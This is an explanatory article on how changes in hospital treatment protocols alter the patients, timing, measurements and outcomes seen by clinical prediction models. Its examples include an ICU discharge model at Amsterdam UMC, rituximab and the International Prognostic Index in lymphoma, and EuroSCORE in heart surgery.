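# How Changes in Treatment Protocols Alter the Patients a Clinical Prediction Model Should See

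## How a prediction model's patient population is defined

A clinical prediction model is a formula or learned program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the risk of a stated outcome within a stated time. Doctors can use one to judge how likely a patient is to die in hospital or return to intensive care. Developers build the model from the records of past patients selected by rules, such as including only adults or only people who stayed longer than twelve hours. Some of these rules depend on treatment. If a model covers patients who have come off a ventilator, its population depends on when the hospital takes people off ventilators and what care the ordinary wards can offer them afterwards. When the hospital changes its practice, the model is applied to different patients, and patients with the same recorded data may have different outcomes from before.

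### The discharge model at Amsterdam UMC

Doctors in the intensive care unit (ICU) of Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, helped to develop a model for deciding when to move a patient from the ICU to an ordinary ward. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *AI innovation can save lives in ICU*, an October 2022 interview with one of these doctors and a co-founder of the software company Pacmed, describes the risks of moving a patient too early or too late. A patient who leaves too early may deteriorate and have to return, with a greater chance of death than if they had stayed. Staying too long is also unhealthy, and it blocks a scarce bed.

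Thoral, Fornasa and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning on AmsterdamUMCdb for ICU Discharge Decision Support*, trained a model to estimate the risk that a patient returns to the ICU or dies within 7 days of leaving it. This outcome followed 5.3% of the 14,105 admissions they used, which dated from 2004 to 2016. The inputs included physiological measurements, laboratory results and treatment data, and nutritional support was among the most predictive. They tested the model on 3,929 cases from 2016 to 2019. Testing on patients treated later than those in the training data is called temporal validation.

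Pacmed turned the model into a product, Pacmed Critical. It is intended to help intensivists (ICU doctors) find the best moment to move a patient to the ward, according to *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (de Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023). *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) reported that three Dutch hospitals were using the software in clinical practice. ICT&Health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (August 2026) described the prediction as one more piece of information for the doctor, who remains responsible for the decision.

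A patient's risk changes from day to day, so a model also needs an index time, the moment in the patient's course at which it makes its prediction. Here the index time is when doctors are already considering discharge. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, used records from the same ICU and the same 7-day outcome. Their full dataset had 58,142 rows, one for each day that each of 15,753 patients spent in the unit. To match the index time, they trained predictive models only on each patient's last day. The excluded rows, nearly three quarters of the total, describe patients of the same ICU on days when the model was not meant to make a prediction.

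### Criteria and protocols

Inclusion criteria are the conditions that a patient, or a moment in a patient's stay, must meet to be included in a model's data and covered by its intended use. Exclusion criteria remove cases that meet those conditions but have another characteristic that could invalidate the analysis. The word "criteria" on its own usually covers both.

Exclusion criteria can remove many admissions. When de Hond and colleagues tested the Amsterdam model on records from Leiden University Medical Center, they excluded 6,070 admissions and kept 10,052. Of those excluded, 2,198 ended in a move to the medium care unit, 1,980 ended in death in the ICU, 1,056 lasted less than 12 hours, 616 ended in a transfer to another hospital's ICU, and 220 involved palliative care. The largest exclusion follows from the model's purpose, which is to predict the risk patients face when close monitoring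 ends. Patients in a medium care unit are monitored about as closely as those in an ICU, whereas patients on a ward are monitored much less.

Exclusion lists also differ between studies of nominally the same tool. Dam and colleagues excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate or do-not-intubate orders, and also excluded stays of more than 30 days. The Leiden list includes neither criterion.

Researchers can apply several of these criteria only to complete records, because a doctor at the bedside doesn't yet know which day will be a patient's last in the ICU or who will die there. In a study of the software that started in Amsterdam and Leiden in 2022, the treatment team instead decides whether a patient is eligible for discharge and only then consults the software, according to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah's *NCT05497505* (2022). A patient is eligible if they need no treatment that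 only the ICU can provide, such as mechanical ventilation, high-flow oxygen, drugs that support the circulation, or continuous renal replacement therapy (a slow form of dialysis).

A hospital's treatment protocol determines which treatments only the ICU can provide. The protocol is the set of rules, written or customary, that determine which patients get which treatment, when and where. The treatment policy describes the protocol in practice as the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives each treatment. If 70 of every 100 patients with a certain oxygen level get high-flow oxygen, the policy at that level is 0.7 for that treatment. The Amsterdam model's training data depend on protocol even where no criterion mentions a treatment, because doctors follow local practice when deciding which day will be a patient's last in the ICU.

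### Ranking, calibration and shift

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Thoral and colleagues measured 0.78 on their later patients, so in 78 of 100 such pairs, the patient who came back or died had the higher predicted risk. The predictions are useful but far from certain. With an alarm threshold at 6% risk, the model flagged 72% of the patients who had the outcome and 30% of those who didn't. Because the outcome is rare, only about 15 of every 100 flagged patients had it.

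Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the share of patients who have the outcome. If a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk each, about 40 of them should return or die. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Dam and colleagues deliberately did not recalibrate their models locally before testing each on other hospitals' patients. A model trained at OLVG, an Amsterdam teaching hospital, ranked Amsterdam UMC's heart surgery patients almost as well as the local model did (AUROC 0.756 against 0.773). But its average predicted risk for them was 8.5%, while 2.2% had the outcome. With a 6% threshold, a heart surgery patient with that average prediction would have set off the alarm.

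This problem is a form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is applied to. Here *x* denotes a patient's recorded characteristics and *y* denotes the outcome, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Either the mix of characteristics, *p*(*x*), or the outcome risk for given characteristics, *p*(*y*|*x*), can change.

Suppose that 20% of patients in the training data had recently been on a ventilator, and that 10% of those patients had the outcome, compared with 4% of everyone else. The overall outcome rate would be 5.2%.

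- Covariate shift is a change in the mix of characteristics, and in the strict sense the risk for given characteristics stays the same. If the share of recently ventilated patients rises to 50%, the overall rate rises to 7%, yet a model that learned "10%" and "4%" is still right about both groups.
- Concept shift is a change in the outcome risk of patients with the same recorded characteristics. If the mix stays put but better ward care halves the risk of the recently ventilated to 5%, the model now overstates their risk by a factor of two.
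- Both can happen together, and then the overall rate misleads. With half the patients recently ventilated and their risk at 5%, it comes to 4.5%, lower than at the start although more of the patients belong to the riskier group.

Real data seldom show clearly whether a difference between hospitals is concept shift or covariate shift. In data from Dam and colleagues, 4.3% of heart surgery patients at OLVG had the outcome, compared with 2.2% at Amsterdam UMC. This could be concept shift, with similar patients faring better at one hospital, or covariate shift within the broad category of heart surgery, with one hospital doing simpler operations on healthier patients.

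Some papers use "covariate shift" more loosely. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, apply the term whenever *p*(*x*) differs between training and use, noting in a footnote that others also require *p*(*y*|*x*) to stay the same. Zadorozhny and colleagues list changes in demographics, treatment protocols and data collection as examples of covariate shift. Under the strict definition, a protocol change would qualify only if it left the risk unchanged for every kind of patient, but hospitals often change treatments to lower some patients' risk.

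The looser usage suits the tools that both groups examined. A patient unlike those the model was trained on is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and other patients are in-distribution. An OOD detector uses only *x* to compute a novelty score, which should be higher the less a patient resembles the training data. In the concept-shift example above, no patient's characteristics changed, so no novelty score would change.

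### Static and dynamic criteria

Zadorozhny and colleagues use eligibility criteria as a practical way to test whether a detector works on hospital records. They train the detector only on patients who meet the criteria, then score the patients who don't. A good detector should give the ineligible patients higher novelty scores.

They sorted the possible test groups by the type of criterion that excludes the patients. Static criteria, such as age and race, are fixed or nearly fixed during an episode of care. Dynamic criteria, such as treatment and length of stay, concern a clinical status that can change. For the Amsterdam data, they name ventilation, medication and being far from discharge. Patients with a new or underrepresented disease, such as COVID-19 in 2020, form a separate category. A researcher with records over time can build a dynamic group by splitting the data on a criterion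 that changes or on the treatment that patients received.

Under this scheme, most of the discharge model's criteria are dynamic, including needing a ventilator, receiving palliative care, and being on the last day of the stay. Age under 18 is static.

Their description of the dynamic category, though, combines two different cases. It covers patients who should be out of the data at present but whose status may change over time, which "can be caused by a change in the treatment protocol". Whether a patient belongs in the data can change because the patient's condition changes, or because the rule for inclusion changes while the patient stays exactly as ill as before. These cases need separate names, so the first is called a status change here and the second a rule change.

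### A status change and a rule change in the discharge model

A patient with pneumonia might be on a ventilator on Monday, come off it on Wednesday, need high-flow oxygen (warmed, humidified oxygen at a high rate through the nose) until Thursday evening, and need only an ordinary oxygen tube on Friday. Under the 2022 study's eligibility rule, she is outside the model's population from Monday to Thursday and inside it on Friday. Because the rule stayed the same all week, this is a status change, which nearly every ICU patient who recovers goes through.

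A rule change can bring a patient into the model's population even if her condition stays the same. High-flow oxygen is on the study's list of ICU treatments, but hospitals disagree about whether it must be given in the ICU. Janssen, Türk and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Outcome of High-Flow Nasal Oxygen Therapy Outside ICU Setting*, followed 608 COVID-19 patients in ten Dutch hospitals between December 2020 and July 2021. All ten hospitals gave the treatment in the ICU and seven gave it on ordinary wards; two allowed it on the ward only after a first trial in the ICU. Amsterdam UMC was not among the ten, and the Dutch study does not cover its rules. But if, hypothetically, it allowed high-flow oxygen on its wards from 1 March, the Thursday patient would be ineligible for discharge on 28 February, while a patient with identical measurements would be eligible on 1 March and the model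 would be applied to her.

The written criterion would not need rewording, because it refers to treatment that only the ICU can provide, and which treatments those are depends on the protocol. The model's documentation would therefore show no change to the inclusion rule.

The new rule could also affect patients who already met the criteria. The outcome includes readmission, and a ward that can give high-flow oxygen may be able to keep a deteriorating patient it would once have sent back to the ICU. In Janssen and colleagues' study, 193 of the 379 patients who started the treatment on a ward never went to the ICU. The figure is only suggestive, because these patients were entering hospital care with COVID-19 and had not recently left an ICU. If something similar happened after ICU discharge, the readmission risk would fall for patients with unchanged characteristics, which is concept shift.

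Status changes are easy to study because ordinary records are full of them. A researcher can check whether a detector scores days on a ventilator, or days long before discharge, as more novel than last days. Zadorozhny and colleagues ran such tests on the Amsterdam data, but none compared patients before and after the date of a protocol change. A high score in such a test is evidence that the detector recognises patients whom the current rule excludes. To find out whether the model's predictions would hold for patients included under a new rule, researchers need records from before and after the known date of a rule change.

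Records of ICU patients on high-flow oxygen before 1 March show roughly what measurements the model would receive afterwards, and they are useful for checking how a detector responds. But nobody sent those patients to a ward in that state, so only data from patients discharged under the new rule can show how many return or die within 7 days.

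## How a protocol change shifts the data

Allowing high-flow oxygen on the wards can change who is eligible for ICU discharge and how many patients return. Some patients also become eligible a day or two earlier in their illness, and ICU staff may order fewer blood tests for patients they expect to move soon. These changes affect the data in different ways, and some do not appear in the model's inputs.

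### Who reaches the model

Let *S*ₜ be 1 for a patient who is eligible under the protocol of period *t*, and 0 for anyone else. The patients whose data the model receives in that period follow the distribution

*p*(*x* | *S*ₜ = 1) = *p*(*S*ₜ = 1 | *x*) × *p*(*x*) / *p*(*S*ₜ = 1).

On the right, *p*(*x*) is the distribution of characteristics among all the patients the hospital treats, and *p*(*S*ₜ = 1 | *x*) is the share of patients with characteristics *x* whom the protocol makes eligible. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. A new protocol changes the eligible share, so the mix of patients the model receives can change even if the hospital treats exactly the same people.

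A hypothetical hospital discharges 1,000 patients a year from its ICU, and 50 of them (5%) return or die within 7 days. Its wards then begin to accept sicker patients, which adds 250 discharges a year with a 12% risk, so 30 more patients return or die. The overall rate rises to 6.4% (80 of 1,250), although no patient's risk has changed. If the record includes what makes the added patients sicker, this is covariate shift in the strict sense.

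A model can still make inaccurate predictions under strict covariate shift. If its training data include no discharged patients as sick as the newcomers, it will estimate the newcomers' risk by extrapolating from less sick patients, and may miss the 12%.

The mix of patients can also change while the written criteria stay the same. *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects that Vary by Treatment Initiation* (Benz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) covers weight-loss surgery from 2005 to 2011 at three sites of Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation. The study included only adults with a body mass index (BMI) above 35. That threshold stayed the same throughout, but the average BMI of the surgical patients fell from 47.5 in January 2005 to 43.8 in December 2011.

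### When in the illness the model makes its prediction

A protocol change can keep the same patients in the data but move the index time. With high-flow oxygen available on the wards, the pneumonia patient could leave the ICU on Thursday instead of Friday. The model then receives Thursday's measurements, when the patient is sicker, and the 7-day window for counting a return to the ICU starts a day earlier. In the Amsterdam records, Zadorozhny and colleagues observed that the further patients were from discharge, the less their data resembled the training data.

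Screening rules change the index time of models that start from a diagnosis. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung cancer programme that screens people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked, while everyone else is tested only after seeing a doctor about symptoms. If the programme covered a wider age range and people who never smoked, doctors would find some cancers sooner, before the patient had lost much weight. Weight loss is a consequence of the disease, so a model that uses it as a sign of lung cancer would be applied to patients who have the cancer but have not yet lost much weight.

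Earlier diagnosis can also change the recorded outcome, even if it does nothing for the patient. Someone who dies of cancer in December 2030 has survived two years if diagnosed in December 2028, and four if diagnosed in December 2026. For a model of death within three years of diagnosis, *y* is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the date of death is the same. This is called lead-time bias. Ho, Davies and colleagues suspected it in thyroid cancer, where doctors increasingly diagnose tumours that cause no symptoms. They also pointed to length bias, in which survival rates rise while the number of deaths stays the same, because a growing share of the tumours that doctors find are slow-growing. Length bias changes which patients enter the data, and one change in diagnostic practice can produce both biases.

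### What staff measure and record

Suppose ICU doctors order a lactate test, which can reveal poor oxygen supply to the tissues, mainly for patients who worry them. A model can then use the mere presence of a result as a sign of risk. If a new protocol requires the test for every patient every morning, having a result no longer indicates risk, even though the patients are as ill as before.

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) formally defined this problem in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. "Clinical presence" is their term for the process by which a health system observes its patients. They distinguish *X*, the characteristics that staff could observe, from *X*\*, the ones staff do observe. Their variable *O* records which tests staff carried out, and *E* is the time since the last contact.

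In a clinical presence shift, the distribution of patients' conditions, *p*(*X*), and the link between condition and outcome, *p*(*Y*|*X*, *E*, *O*), stay the same while *p*(*E*, *O*) changes. This changes both *p*(*X*\*), which looks like covariate shift, and *p*(*Y*|*X*\*), which looks like concept shift. A model that uses only *X*\* is affected by both.

They tested the idea on 31,692 ICU patients from one Boston hospital, using 21 kinds of laboratory test from the first 24 hours to predict later death. The public version of these records scrambles dates but keeps the day of the week, so they compared weekdays with weekends, when staff less often tested patients who went on to do well. They trained each type of model once on weekday admissions and once on weekend admissions, then tested both versions on weekend patients. They compared the versions by C-index, a measure similar to AUROC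 but for survival times. The two versions differed by 0.016 on average for a network that ignored the timing and absence of tests, and by 0.011 for one that also learned to predict which tests staff would order next and when.

Those figures have standard deviations of about 0.01, so the advantage of the second network is uncertain. Weekend patients also tend to have worse outcomes, so the comparison mixes a change in testing with a change in patients. Discarding information about timing and missing tests brought no gain in portability in this experiment, which counts against the common practice of discarding it for that purpose.

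New tests can also change what a recorded category means. The best-known case is the Will Rogers phenomenon, named after an American comedian. *Non-metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer in the epoch of PSMA-ligand PET/CT* retells his joke that when the "Okies" moved from Oklahoma to California, they raised the average intelligence of both states.

In an invented example, doctors classify 100 patients as having local cancer and 100 as having cancer that has spread. In 20 of the "local" patients, the cancer has spread but existing tests can't detect it. Survival is 80% for truly local disease, 50% for hidden spread and 30% for obvious spread, so the recorded survival rates are 74% for the local group and 30% for the other. A better scanner then leads doctors to move the 20 patients to the second group. Survival rises to 80% in the local group and 33% in the other, but 104 of the 200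 patients survive in both periods. A model that uses stage as an input and was trained to predict 74% survival for local disease now underestimates survival in the local group, although no patient's prospects have changed.

Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, found this pattern in lung cancer. Patients first treated in 1977 had higher six-month survival in each of the three main stages than patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. New imaging had revealed metastases that earlier methods would have missed. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which imaging doesn't change, the two cohorts had similar survival.

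The later cohort also had higher survival as a whole, which moving patients between stages can't produce. *The Will Rogers phenomenon* points to a "zero-time shift", meaning that, judged by the older kinds of test alone, the 1977 patients began treatment at a more favourable point in their disease. So the cohorts differed in the timing of treatment as well as in how patients were staged.

A current example is PSMA-PET, a scan that detects a protein on prostate cancer cells and finds smaller deposits than conventional imaging does. In the registry data in *Real-world use of PSMA imaging in metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer*, use of the scan at the diagnosis of metastatic disease rose from 8% in 2016 to 62% in 2021. Median survival was 78.3 months for patients staged with PSMA-PET and 40.0 months for those staged by conventional imaging alone. The 78.3-month figure is provisional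 because 69% of the PSMA-PET group were still alive or had left follow-up when the analysis ended.

Two patients with the same number of recorded deposits may therefore have quite different diseases. *Cytoreductive Radical Prostatectomy in Oligometastatic Prostate Cancer* warns against comparing a man whose PSMA-PET shows two small lymph-node deposits with a man whose conventional scan shows two bone metastases. PSMA-PET can also change which patients are eligible. A model for men whose cancer resists hormone treatment but has not visibly spread could lose most of its population, because PSMA-PET finds spread in many of them.

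Stage migration also occurs without a new machine when surgeons examine more lymph nodes during lung cancer operations, as *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* explains. Survival in the whole cohort is a safer measure than survival by stage because moving patients between stages doesn't change it.

A recorded treatment can change meaning in the same way. Butler and colleagues imagine a model that predicts severe dementia within two years and has a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, among its inputs. A prescription signals that severe dementia is near in a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, but not in one that prescribes it at the first signs, so a model trained in the first clinic will overpredict severe dementia in the second. Unless data from the new clinic were available for an adjustment, Butler and colleagues would leave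 out the prescription and keep a blood or spinal-fluid marker of the disease, which they expect to be stable across clinics.

### What treatment does to the outcome

The same patients can arrive at the same moment with the same records and still face a different risk, because of the care they get afterwards. For patients with characteristics *x* in period *t*, the observed risk is a weighted average over the possible treatments *a*:

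*p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) = Σₐ πₜ(*a*|*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*).

Here πₜ(*a*|*x*) is the treatment policy, and *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*) is the risk of such patients when they receive treatment *a*.

Another invented example has one type of patient and one drug. The outcome occurs in 20% of patients without the drug and 10% of patients with it. At first, 20% of patients receive the drug, so the observed risk is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. A new protocol raises coverage to 80%, and the observed risk falls to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%. A model trained in the first period still predicts 18%, which overstates the risk by half. If patients start the drug after the index time, the model's inputs look the same in both periods.

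Losing access to a beneficial treatment raises the risk instead. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) simulates a population in which about three quarters of patients get a treatment that lowers a numerical outcome by 10 points. If everyone's odds of treatment fall to a tenth of what they were, the expected outcome for a patient in the middle of the range rises from 9.4 to 14.6. An ordinary regression fitted to the original data no longer matches the outcomes. The simulation is motivated by the question of how a patient's five-year risk of death would change if heart transplants became much harder to get.

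In multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, one-year relative survival rose from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, attribute the rise to better treatment. Changes in diagnosis over those forty years may account for part of it, for the reasons Feinstein found in lung cancer. Chen and colleagues call a change in *p*(*y*|*x*) "label shift", but Butler and colleagues use that term for a change in the overall outcome rate *p*(*y*) when the distribution of features among patients with each outcome stays the same.

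The formula separates the hospital's decisions from the effects of its treatments. This separation is useful only if *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*) stays the same when the policy πₜ changes. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) makes a similar division in causal graphs, treating prescribing policy as liable to change and medical effects, such as a beta blocker's effect on blood pressure, as stable.

The assumption fails if the treatment changes but keeps the same name. Benz and colleagues estimated the effect of weight-loss surgery separately for each of 84 months. Compared with no surgery, an operation at the start of 2005 reduced body weight after three years by an extra 27.4 percentage points, while one at the end of 2011 reduced it by an extra 18.3. But "surgery" covered two operations. Gastric bypass had an average effect of 23.1 points, and sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler operation that no eligible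 patient had before June 2007, had an average effect of 16.3. Much of the decline probably reflects the introduction of sleeve gastrectomy.

The patients also changed, as their falling BMI shows. To separate this from changes in the surgery, Benz and colleagues estimated what each month's surgery would have done for every other month's patients. They estimated that between 68% and 81% of the variation in weight change after six months was not explained by patient mix. Changes in the surgery may not account for all of that share, since flaws in the statistical model or unrecorded differences between patients would also count towards it.

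### Selection on traits missing from the record

The stability of *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*) also fails when a protocol selects patients by a trait that affects the outcome and isn't in the record. Call the trait *u*. It might be a weak cough, which makes it hard to clear the lungs and which a database of laboratory results and vital signs may not contain. Among eligible patients,

*p*(*y*|*x*, *a*, *S*ₜ = 1) = Σᵤ *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*, *u*) × *p*(*u*|*x*, *a*, *S*ₜ = 1).

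The first factor is a fact about lungs and treatments, so it can stay fixed when the protocol changes. The second factor, the share of patients with each value of *u*, changes with the protocol.

Suppose now that the 1,000 discharges at 5% risk and the 250 at 12% have the same recorded characteristics and get the same treatment. The newcomers differ only in having an unrecorded weak cough, for which doctors used to keep them in the ICU. After the protocol change, the risk for patients with this record rises from 5% to 6.4%. Selection has caused concept shift, although no treatment's effect has changed. In the earlier example, the record contained the trait that distinguished the newcomers, so the same numbers were a case of covariate shift.

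Doctors' choice of treatment can also make the recorded *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*) differ from the risk that patients would have if given treatment *a*. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) gives two conditions under which the two are equal. The outcome recorded for a treated patient must be the one that the treatment would produce, and *x* must contain every trait that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Researchers can't test these conditions from the data alone, so they have to judge them from medical knowledge.

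Schulam and Saria then simulated patients under three treatment policies. On data from each policy, they trained an ordinary model and a counterfactual model, which estimates what would happen without further treatment, and compared the risk scores for the same test patients. Policies A and B met the conditions. Training on data from B instead of A changed the ordinary model's scores, which range from 0 to 1, by 0.083 on average and lowered its AUROC from 0.853 to 0.832. The counterfactual model's scores changed by 0.001. Training on data from policy C, which broke the conditions, changed the counterfactual model's scores by 0.128 and lowered its AUROC from 0.872 to 0.829. Modelling treatment explicitly therefore removed the dependence on policy only when the record was complete enough.

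Selection can also create a false link between two recorded traits. Butler and colleagues describe a model of readmission for heart failure, built in a specialised hospital with strict admission rules. In their example, asthma and heart failure are unrelated in the general population, but either can get a patient admitted. Patients without asthma needed worse heart failure to be admitted, so asthma looks protective. In a community hospital that admits more freely, the link weakens and the model's predictions for patients with asthma become less accurate. Asthma also looked protective in a pneumonia model that Schulam and Saria discuss, but the cause there was treatment, because the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

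### Tracing a shift to its cause

The two asthma examples have the same statistical signature and call for different remedies. For this reason Butler and colleagues classify shifts by their source in health care:

- Population-level shifts are changes in the patients themselves, including how ill they are and who gets access to care.
- Exposure, selection and observation-level shifts come from the way institutions admit, treat and measure patients.
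- Definition-level shifts change what a recorded term means. The revision of the sepsis criteria from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, for example, replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction.

A single protocol change can fall into more than one category. To work out the consequences, Butler and colleagues draw a causal graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, and add a square for whatever differs between settings, such as the protocol. An arrow from the square to a variable means that the protocol can alter how that variable arises. For high-flow oxygen on the wards, arrows would run from the square to eligibility, index time, measurement and later treatment. Omitting an arrow means assuming that the protocol does not directly affect that variable. A doctor who knows the unit can dispute that assumption before any new data arrive.

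The graph also helps to predict where a change will show.

| What the protocol changes | Visible in the inputs | Visible only in outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | A new mix of diagnoses, ages or oxygen support | A different risk behind the same record, if an unrecorded trait sets the newcomers apart |
| When the model makes its prediction | Measurements typical of an earlier stage of illness | The effect of starting the outcome window sooner |
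| What staff measure and record | More or fewer tests, longer gaps, a different spread of stages or codes | A changed risk for patients with a given stage, code or missing test |
| What treatment patients get afterwards | Nothing | The whole change |

The last row applies to treatment that starts after the index time. Treatment that starts earlier can appear in the inputs, as the donepezil prescription does.

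Outcome data can reflect all of these changes, but they don't identify the cause, and small changes are hard to tell from chance. In the ward example, the hospital would compare 50 outcomes among 1,000 patients with 80 among 1,250. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so even a full year of data on each side of the change would not settle whether the rate had shifted. With 1,000 patients in each period, the fall from 18% to 12% would be easy to distinguish from chance. The wait for complete outcomes also varies, from 7 days for the discharge model to two years for the dementia model.

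## Documented cases of treatment change and model error

The clearest evidence that a treatment change can make a prediction model less accurate would come from a health system that changed one treatment on a known date, kept everything else constant, and measured the model's calibration and AUROC before and after. Lymphoma care in British Columbia, Canada, came fairly close to this in 2001. In heart surgery, kidney injury and cardiovascular disease, researchers have measured the models' errors, but many things changed at once, so it is harder to attribute the errors to any particular treatment.

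### Rituximab and the International Prognostic Index

Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma is an aggressive cancer of the immune system. For more than two decades the standard treatment was CHOP, three chemotherapy drugs plus a steroid. Doctors estimated a patient's prospects with the International Prognostic Index (IPI), a score based on records of patients treated between 1982 and 1987. A patient gets one point each for age over 60, a raised blood level of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, advanced stage, poor general fitness, and disease in more than one site outside the lymph nodes. Patients with 0 or 1 point are low-risk, and those with 4 or 5 are high-risk.

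Rituximab, an antibody that attacks the cancerous cells, became available in British Columbia on 1 March 2001, according to *An enhanced International Prognostic Index (NCCN-IPI)* (Zhou, Sehn and colleagues, 2013). The province adopted a policy recommending rituximab combined with CHOP, known as R-CHOP, for everyone with newly diagnosed advanced disease. *Introduction of Combined CHOP Plus Rituximab Therapy Dramatically Improved Outcome* (Sehn, Donaldson and colleagues, 2005) compared 140 patients from the 18 months before the policy with 152 from the 18 months after it. After adjustment for age and IPI score, the later patients' risk of death was 0.43 times that of the earlier ones (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.66).

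This is good evidence that rituximab lowered the death rate. Sehn and colleagues compared two periods, so their result doesn't depend on which patients doctors chose for the new drug. Other parts of care also had little time to change in three years, and earlier research had shown that rituximab helps older patients. Better scans might have moved some milder cases into the advanced group, as happened in Feinstein's lung cancer data, but that is unlikely to explain why the death rate fell by more than half so quickly.

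Zhou and colleagues reported survival by IPI group for 1,138 British Columbia patients who had R-CHOP from March 2001 onwards, and for 1,650 patients diagnosed at seven American cancer centres between 2000 and 2010. Both cohorts did better than the original index predicted.

| IPI risk group | Five-year survival predicted by the original index | British Columbia, R-CHOP | American centres, 2000–2010 |
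|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73% | 84% | 90% |
| Low-intermediate | 51% | 72% | 77% |
| High-intermediate | 43% | 54% | 62% |
| High | 26% | 43% | 54% |

The original figures put five-year mortality among high-risk patients at 74%, but it was 57% in British Columbia and 46% at the American centres. Rituximab does not account for all of the improvement, because the original index came from trial patients with several kinds of aggressive lymphoma. High-risk mortality also differed by 11 percentage points between the two later cohorts, although both date from the rituximab era. The American patients were younger (median age 57 against 63) and far fewer were in poor general condition (11% against 37%).

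The order of the four IPI risk groups did not change. Ziepert, Hasenclever and colleagues (2010), in *Standard International Prognostic Index Remains a Valid Predictor of Outcome*, studied 1,062 trial patients who received rituximab. Each IPI factor raised a patient's relative risk by about as much as it had under CHOP chemotherapy alone, and they found no interaction between rituximab and the chemotherapy.

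If a drug multiplies every patient's death rate by the same factor *h*, a survival probability *S* becomes *S* to the power *h*. With *h* = 0.43, the original predictions of 73%, 51%, 43% and 26% become 87%, 75%, 70% and 56%. The groups stay in the same order, but the gap between the best and worst shrinks from 47 points to 31. The observed gaps were 41 points in British Columbia and 36 at the American centres. The calculation is rough because the 0.43 comes from a small study with a median follow-up of only 24 months after the policy.

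The narrower gap explains why researchers could reach seemingly contradictory conclusions about the IPI. *The revised International Prognostic Index (R-IPI) is a better predictor of outcome* (2007) reported that under R-CHOP the old index distinguished only two risk groups and no longer identified any group with less than a 50% chance of survival. Ziepert and colleagues concluded that the index was still valid. The 2007 study focused on how useful the groups were to a doctor, while Ziepert and colleagues focused on whether the risk factors still predicted outcome.

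The revised index uses the same five factors but sorts patients into three groups, with 0, 1–2 or 3–5 points. Four-year survival in these groups was 94%, 79% and 55%. The new groups come with up-to-date survival figures, but they rank patients less well because merging groups discards information about who is at higher risk. Ruppert, Dixon and colleagues (2020), in *International prognostic indices in diffuse large B-cell lymphoma*, compared the scores in 2,124 trial patients treated with R-CHOP or a variant, and found a C-index of 0.590 for the revised index and 0.626 for the original.

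Zhou and colleagues instead built a new score, the NCCN-IPI, with finer bands for age and lactate dehydrogenase. It ranked patients better than the IPI in their own data (0.80 against 0.74) and in British Columbia (0.77 against 0.74), but the two scores were nearly equal in Ruppert and colleagues' trial patients (0.632 against 0.626). In *Improved prognostic stratification using NCCN- and GELTAMO-international prognostic index*, a study of 439 patients on R-CHOP, five-year survival was 31.4% in the NCCN-IPI's high-risk group and 45.7% in the IPI's, so the newer score identifies a sicker group. Neither successor has fully replaced the IPI, which researchers still used in 2023 to decide who could enter trials.

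### Heart surgery scores

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery from their age, other illnesses, heart function and type of operation. Its developers built it in 1999 with data from eight European countries, according to the review *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. It increasingly overestimated deaths in England and Wales, according to *Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery*, which covers 317,292 operations between April 2001 and March 2011. Hospital mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37, while AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

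The predictions rose because the recorded patients looked riskier. Their average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2, and the share having only a coronary bypass, the most common operation, fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. If the score had stayed as accurate as it was in 2001, an average prediction of 7.6% would have meant a mortality of about 5.8%, but actual mortality was less than half that.

Better care probably contributed to both trends. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) relays the suggestion that improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. If so, the same improvements lowered the risk for a given patient (concept shift) and led surgeons to operate on riskier patients (covariate shift).

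Changes in patients or in record-keeping could also explain such errors. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of British operations, found that mortality among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4%, although their EuroSCORE stayed high. It attributes the fall to better anaesthetic and perioperative care, but adds that people of a given age may have become fitter. More thorough recording of patients' other illnesses would also raise predicted risk, even if the patients had not changed.

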